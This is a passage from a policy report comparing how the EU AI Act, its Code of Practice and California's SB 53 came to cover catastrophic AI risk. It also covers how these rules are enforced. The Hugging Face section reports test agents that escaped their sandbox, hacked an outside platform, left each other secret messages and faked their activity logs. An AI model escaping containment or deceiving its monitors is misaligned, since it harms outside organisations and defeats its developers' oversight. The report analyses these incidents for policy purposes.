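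The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that an exemption would go "completely against the European values of protecting the public", and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the philosopher Luciano Floridi made similar arguments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute all called for requirements, and several groups favoured tiers. Stanford CRFM, the source for most of these positions, was promoting its own two-tier proposal. After the joint paper, Amnesty International's EU branch accused the three governments of putting the Act at risk, and the organisation's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, also responded publicly.

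### State invention or borrowed idea?

The dates suggest that the state originated this safeguard. A Council draft covered general-purpose systems in May 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for risk assessment, testing and mitigation in its Article 28b. Anthropic published its first safety framework three months after that vote, and OpenAI followed ten days after the December deal on the Act. Both frameworks came too late to inspire Article 28b, and OpenAI's also came too late to influence the deal.

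The structure of the AI Act's rules for models also drew on earlier EU law. The Digital Services Act of 2022 sets basic duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms, which must assess "systemic risks". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the AI Act's two tiers to this law, and the right to contest a classification to the Digital Markets Act, also of 2022. Under the November draft, a large platform that followed the Digital Services Act's rules on risk would normally satisfy the corresponding duties for a model built into its service.

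There is also evidence of borrowing, most clearly in the compute threshold. The Grenoble analysis credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with suggesting that capable models be regulated by compute, but its footnote cites a study of trends in computation, which is weak support for a claim about regulation. A July 2023 paper on frontier models is stronger evidence. It proposed that any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 FLOPs could be treated as potentially dangerous, and the Spanish draft used the same number four months later. The negotiators could have found such a round figure elsewhere, but the method of presuming danger above a fixed amount of compute was already public. It is unproven how much of the credit belongs to independent researchers and how much to developers' own staff.

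The catastrophic part of the definition also seems to be borrowed. The explanatory text refers to international attention to weapons development, cyberattacks, interference with physical systems, and models that replicate themselves or train other models. This closely resembles the list of dangers that seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 they would test for. Nobody has shown who drafted that list, so the resemblance doesn't tell us whether it originally came from a government or a developer.

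Safety researchers may have influenced Parliament too. Article 28b required foundation models to have several qualities, including "corrigibility", a term AI safety researchers use for how readily a system lets people correct it or switch it off. One word is weak evidence, however, and the final duties do not depend on it. The duties may also have drawn on developers' practice, because OpenAI had published its assessment of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, before Parliament voted. But the idea that manufacturers should test a product and reduce its risks before selling it is older than AI, and the 2021 draft of the Act already applied it to high-risk systems.

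On the best reading, European institutions turned product-safety and platform law into duties for model developers, then used an outside idea to decide which developers should bear the heaviest ones. This refutes the claim that only developers guard against catastrophe, because the EU adopted a binding safeguard against catastrophic risk. The claim that developers supplied the content of such safeguards is wrong for the basic duties but might be partly right for the threshold and the list of dangers, depending on who wrote the sources for them.

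The claim that developers acted first is harder to judge. Parliament acted before Anthropic, but it adopted only a negotiating position, which had no legal force and no special focus on catastrophe. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) records that Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, that the Council followed on 21 May, and that the rules on general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025. If the test is who first had a working safeguard, developers were nearly two years ahead.

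The threshold needs its own column because it has a different origin from the duties. The entries for the last two roles show who is responsible under the law, but they are not yet evidence that anyone did the work.

| Role | Duties for systemic-risk models | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Mixed: Parliament and civil society | Mixed: researchers proposed it and the Spanish presidency took it up |
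| Wrote it | State: the EU institutions, drawing on EU product and platform law | Mixed: researchers published the method and negotiators chose 10^25 |
| Made it binding | State: Parliament and the Council | State: Parliament and the Council |
| Carries it out | Developer: evaluates, mitigates, reports and secures | Developer: calculates its compute and notifies the Commission |
| Checks it | State: the AI Office | State: the Commission, which can also designate models itself |

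## Who wrote and who enforces the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests they should run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice fills in these details. A developer that signs the Code can show compliance with the Act by following it, so whoever wrote the Code decided much of what the law requires in practice. If the Code's substance came from company frameworks, the Act would be a weaker counterexample to the claim that developers guard against catastrophe and governments against present harm.

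### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Civil society, which here includes academics and independent researchers, drafted the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a "multi-stakeholder process". The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that there were 13. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, on assessing systemic risk, on technical measures against it, and on companies' internal governance. Most were academics or policy researchers, and none represented a developer. Yoshua Bengio, who had opposed exempting foundation models from the Act, chaired the group on technical measures. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a vice-chair of the governance group, was lead author on the July 2023 paper that had suggested a threshold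 of 10^26 FLOPs.

Nearly a thousand people joined the opening session in September 2024, including developers, rights holders and campaigners. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each. The final text was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

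Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society had to rely mainly on written comments and on questions submitted at large online meetings. The Act itself allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, whereas civil society and academia "may support the process". Developers know best whether a proposed test is feasible, which is a practical reason to give them a larger role, but they also have the most to gain from weakening it. Their greater access gave companies an opportunity to shape the text, but only a comparison of drafts could show whether they used it.

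The Act put catastrophe and discrimination under one definition, but the Code partly separated them again. Early drafts required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The March draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration, and members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that protection of fundamental rights was becoming optional. Under the final Code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find.

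Companies objected that the Code was too demanding. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). However, the Code is voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can prove compliance in another way.

Kaplan's objection still has some force. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but only the Code explicitly requires them to hire outsiders to do it, with exceptions. Yet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act itself. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis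 by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, similarly suggests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If so, the Code has become a standard even for companies that rejected it.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission describes that chapter's contents as "state-of-the-art practices", which implies that someone was already following them. This is truer of some practices than others.

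A signatory writes a framework for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reviews it at least once a year, and sends the original and each new version to the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the first draft of the Code appeared, but the commitment to send them to a regulator is new. In 2023 Anthropic could rewrite its policy without explaining itself to a regulator.

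The four risks that signatories must always assess correspond closely to the four in OpenAI's first framework, which listed persuasion where the Code lists manipulation. But the Code did not simply follow what companies were doing when it was finished in July 2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April, and Google DeepMind did not add manipulation to its own until September. The wider search for risks to health, rights and society comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

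To analyze a model's risks, signatories test it, work out how it could lead to harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, and keep monitoring it after release. Testing has clear precedents, such as the assessment of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in March 2023. There are fewer precedents for estimating probabilities, because the early company frameworks relied mostly on whether a model had reached a given capability. Developers had also used outside testers before the Code, but they decided when to invite them. The Code requires independent evaluators unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

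Before releasing a model, a signatory decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using acceptance criteria it set in advance. These normally include tiers of capability and a margin of safety. Of the Code's steps, this one is closest to the companies' own documents. Anthropic's safety levels are tiers of this kind, and OpenAI's rule on which models it would release is an acceptance criterion.

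The Code does not specify the threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. One developer might set it at helping a biology student make a known pathogen, while another might set it only at helping someone with no training, and both could be following the procedure correctly. Here the EU adopted a method that developers had already published and let them choose its most important value, which is good evidence that developers supplied the content of catastrophic-risk rules.

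Safety mitigations include filtering training data, training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it in stages. Security mitigations protect the model weights from theft by outsiders or employees. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered both kinds. However, a published promise about security is poor evidence of practice, since scores for the similar White House promise were low.

A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office a model report for each model, with its test results, its mitigations and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Developers already published similar reports, called "system cards", describing how they had tested new models. But a developer chooses what to put in a system card, and readers can't demand the rest. The duty to justify a release to a regulator has no precedent in company practice.

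**Incident reporting.** A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines came mainly from the state. The early company frameworks had none, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already set limits of two, ten and fifteen days for comparable incidents.

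Older company texts therefore cover most of the precautions inside a company, but much less of what a company owes to outsiders. An older text doesn't prove that the 13 experts borrowed from it. Both could have drawn on a common source, such as ARC Evals, whose approach Anthropic had adopted, or the older practice of risk management in aviation and nuclear power. How closely they match also depends on how loosely one compares them. "Companies tested for dangerous capabilities" matches the analysis step, but "companies had independent experts test every new frontier model" does not.

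### Signatories and refusals

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU Code of Practice. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of one chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
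| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Absent from the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

The list of signatories has become shorter. For instance, the European Commission still listed a company called Accexible in April 2026 but no longer did by September. The number of signatures matters less than who signed, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Among the leading American developers, Meta is the main non-signatory.

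xAI's choice is interesting because it follows the split. Elon Musk's company accepted the chapter aimed at catastrophic risk and rejected the two on transparency and copyright, which Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered harmful. It must still meet the Act's requirements on both subjects by other means. One company's preference can't establish a general pattern, especially as Meta refused the safety chapter along with the rest.

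Companies were also under some pressure to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since Meta refused, but a company facing binding duties has good reason to choose the route the regulator has approved in advance. Signatories also keep some influence over how the AI Office applies the Code, through a taskforce that the Office chairs.

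### The first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Acting through the AI Office, it can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or have it recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, cash.ch reports. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

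The AI Office first used these powers that same month, when it sent requests for information about safety and security and about copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the safety and security questions covered protection against theft of a model "by humans or AI", access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on the subject.

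Reports differ on how many companies received which request. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, without dividing them by subject. Euractiv and a legal note on Mondaq give the figure of more than 30 for copyright requests only, while Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) gives it for safety and security requests. Euractiv's version is the most convincing because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen and fits Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The number of companies questioned about safety is therefore unknown and probably well below 30.

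Mätzler and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, date the first requests to 24 August. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv and Borak had both reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from Virkkunen's public announcement. Boursorama (2026) reported on Tuesday 1 September that she had written about enforcement on LinkedIn over the weekend, and 29 August was a Saturday.

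### A question is not a finding

The Commission can request information from a company before it decides whether to open a formal investigation, so a request doesn't mean that the company has broken the law. The Commission can fine a company for failing to assess or mitigate a risk only after establishing a breach. It can also fine a company over the request itself, for instance for giving misleading answers. Accounts differ on whether it can fine a company immediately for not replying. Mondaq's note lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine, while Euractiv says a second request would have to come first. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had replied, so the question did not arise.

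Some headlines overstated the Commission's actions. In October Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI but described only requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also called it an investigation. On 9 November, when ECO and three other Portuguese outlets asked about next steps, Virkkunen replied that requests for information always came first and that it was also possible to open investigations. This suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal one.

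The October reports were about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations, including the software platform Hugging Face. The incidents raised a legal problem that could limit how well the Act guards against catastrophe. Some lawyers argued that the Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model partly supports this argument, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expected this broad reading to lead to litigation.

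The dispute matters because a model can cause a catastrophe without being on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act could require a developer to report an attack by a released model but not the same attack by a more capable model still in testing. The Commission's reading would close part of this gap, but only after the model had escaped. No court has ruled on either reading.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

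In July, officials told Foo (2026) that the two companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. But by November Virkkunen was complaining that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

This is also the main weakness of checks that begin with questions to the company. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments where it can examine advanced models itself. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A panel of 60 scientists, including Bengio, advises on enforcement. Bengio helped write the Code, so he brings useful knowledge to checking compliance with it, but his role makes the panel less independent of the text.

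In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. An earlier issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

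The Commission sent more requests on 2 December, this time about present harm and under a different law. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images.

### The five roles in the Code

The precautions that companies take internally need a separate column from their duties to outsiders, because older company texts exist mainly for the precautions.

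| Role | Precautions: framework, analysis, acceptance criteria, mitigations | Accountability: model reports, incident reports, external evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | State: the Act provides for codes of practice | State: the Act requires documentation and incident reports |
| Wrote it | Mixed: independent experts drafted the text, and developers had published much of the substance | Mixed: independent experts drafted the text, and the Act supplied the duty to report |
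| Made it binding | State: through the Act, since the Code is voluntary | State: through the Act, with external evaluation explicit only in the Code |
| Carries it out | Developer | Mixed: developers report, and outside evaluators do some of the testing |
| Checks it | State: the AI Office has asked questions but announced no finding of breach | State: the AI Office has received incident reports and asked for more information |

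## How much of California's SB 53 came from company frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, is the best case for the view that developers supplied the content of catastrophic-risk rules. The senator who wrote it said it turned companies' voluntary promises into law, and Anthropic endorsed it on similar grounds. But legislators cut a good deal from the bill shortly before passing it, and removing its stricter clauses would have made it resemble company practice even if no one had copied from a company.

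### From the veto to "trust but verify"

Before SB 53, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced another AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOPs and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the whole system down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model killed people or damaged property, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

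Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Eight California members of Congress had written to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and OpenAI's leaders had also opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

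He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was published on 17 June and adopted the principle "trust but verify". The group argued that companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them choose their precautions but make them disclose enough for others to check. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer, as an example of what can happen without such disclosure. It recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having third parties evaluate models, but it did not endorse any bill.

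### What legislators removed in September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure rules for the largest developers. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group's recommendations but also said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises on safety testing by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The release linked to the promises companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Governments had asked for those promises, so developers may not deserve all the credit for their content.

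The July version also contained duties that no company had volunteered for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that month that developers would need yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0. The bill came back in September with amendments dated the 5th, and the committee's second analysis lists the changes.

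| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories without actual harm | Actual harm required in those categories |
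| Risks from models used inside the company | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |

Legislators also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. The committee wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

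These cuts explain part of the resemblance between SB 53 and company practice, but they don't show that companies wrote what was left. The loss of the audits matters most, because they would have provided much of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for.

### What the law requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test.

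To count as catastrophic under SB 53, harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, even if the model caused it.

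A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, secures model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

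All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

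Developers may not retaliate when employees who work on these risks report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these employees can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can sue over breaches of the other duties. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%.

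### The duties one by one

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier company practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds and mitigations | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by May 2024 | Practice made compulsory |
| Weigh the assessments before release | Part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 frameworks | Practice made compulsory |
| Describe how weights are secured | Part of Anthropic's 2023 policy | Practice made compulsory |
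| Publish risk assessments with each new model | System cards | Practice made compulsory |
| Follow the framework and make no false statements about it | A promise the company could rewrite | New as a legal duty |
| Report incidents to the state by a deadline | No deadlines in the early frameworks | New |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | Companies chose what to disclose | New |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Company policy at most | New as a legal right |
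| Decide how much risk is too much | The company's choice | Left to the company |
| Decide how far to use outside assessors | The company's choice | Left to the company |

There is good evidence that legislators borrowed the first group. Wiener said so, the legislature's findings describe company frameworks as an existing best practice, and the law accepts a system card as a transparency report. Anthropic made a broader claim in a letter that the committee reproduces. It listed the bill's main requirements, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, and claimed that they would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the only examples in the letter are published frameworks and system cards. There are none for reporting to a state agency or for protecting whistleblowers, which the working group had recommended.

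SB 53 leaves the most important matters to the companies. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer that never used outside assessors could presumably comply by saying so.

In one respect SB 53 is weaker than the early company frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing models above a certain level of risk, and Anthropic promised to pause if its precautions fell behind. SB 1047 would have made something similar compulsory, but SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. It holds a developer only to the promises in its current framework, which the developer may change if it explains why. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic,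 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

### Who was for it and who was against

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and dozens of civil society organisations and unions supported it. Anthropic was the only leading developer among the registered supporters. It argued that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That argument could be right even though a company that already publishes a framework gains when its rivals have to do the same.

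The registered opponents were all business and trade associations, such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected that a revenue threshold exempts a small company with a dangerous model, as safety advocates might have done. The working group had given the same warning, using the Chinese developer DeepSeek as its example.

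It is harder to say whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. OpenAI is not on the committee's list of opponents, but companies can let an association object for them.

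Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, is the best evidence of OpenAI's position at the time, though it does not mention SB 53 by name. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have left the state with little to enforce against OpenAI, which had just announced that it would sign the Code. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept federal rules in place of its own, but only if they are at least as strict.

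Other critics thought the law was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

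### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that the answers to their test might be there. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. An investigation by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 AI agents had taken part.

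This was close to the kind of event legislators wrote SB 53 for, but OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but gave no detailed reason (CalMatters transcript, 2026). A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

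The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. Three of its four categories require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has claimed damage close to $1 billion.

The fourth category is less clear-cut. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. But the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This was arguably reportable if it also showed materially increased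 catastrophic risk. METR published these findings after the hearing, so Snow may not have known of them when he spoke.

The September amendments probably made a difference here. In July 2025 Wiener had said companies would have to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" within 15 days. The break-in might well have qualified without the later requirement of actual harm. Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered it too, though he was running for Congress when he said so and had an interest in being proved right. SB 1047 would at least have required outside audits.

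Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. Snow made his remark about the threshold when she asked whether Cal OES had received any reports. He also said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but he did not say whether it had received a report. He acknowledged that the public knew of the recent incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Kyla Guru, a manager at Anthropic, raised a different problem. Anthropic had found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations during tests, and one of the models involved was not a frontier model. Lowering the harm threshold would not bring such a model under the law.

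Later that month OpenAI called for a stronger law. In a statement quoted by Engadget, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. A developer was therefore asking the state for a binding safeguard, though only after its own models had shown the need for one.

### Enforcement and the missing audits

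The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The framework calls for special protection against deception and sabotage when a model reaches "high" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The group said that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place.

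The accusation is unproven, and OpenAI could be in breach only because it had written that requirement into its own framework. A rival with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without risking a penalty, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Nothing in the law offsets this incentive, though public criticism of weak frameworks may.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, have already examined it, but on OpenAI's terms. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

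In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It defends the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and argues that the law empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That is more generous than the law deserves, because legislators took out the audits. The guide also calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group, contributed to the guide and has since moved to Anthropic. His move shows how closely the people on the two sides are connected, though it doesn't make the working group's 2025 report a company document.

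California had by then begun to restore the missing part. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but leave developers free not to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly presents them as requiring audits. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a client if their interest in it would compromise their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Developers have some incentive to use an auditor, because an audit can help limit their liability for harm.

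Nine days later Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing approved verifiers inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

### The five roles in SB 53

The auditor laws have no column here because they do not yet oblige developers to do anything.

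| Role | Precautions: framework, thresholds, weight security, published assessments | Accountability: incident reports, internal-risk summaries, whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Mixed: Wiener and the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill | Mixed: Wiener, the sponsors and the governor's working group |
| Wrote it | Developer: the practices came from company frameworks and system cards, some of them promised at governments' request | Mixed: the working group recommended the main duties, and legislators drafted and then narrowed them |
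| Made it binding | State: the legislature and the governor | State: the legislature and the governor |
| Carries it out | Developer: within limits that it largely sets itself | Developer: reports to Cal OES and runs the internal channel |
| Checks it | State: the Attorney General can seek penalties, but nobody conducts routine audits | State: Cal OES reviews what companies send, and the Attorney General can seek penalties |

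## What New York and Illinois added to California's law

In 2025 New York's legislature voted to bar developers from releasing dangerous models, and in 2026 Illinois enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits. California's SB 53 has neither provision. Its precautions came largely from company frameworks, so a state that only copied them would add little evidence about who supplies the content of catastrophic-risk rules. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text but also added duties of their own, including some that developers had not promised to take on.

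### How the RAISE Act shrank

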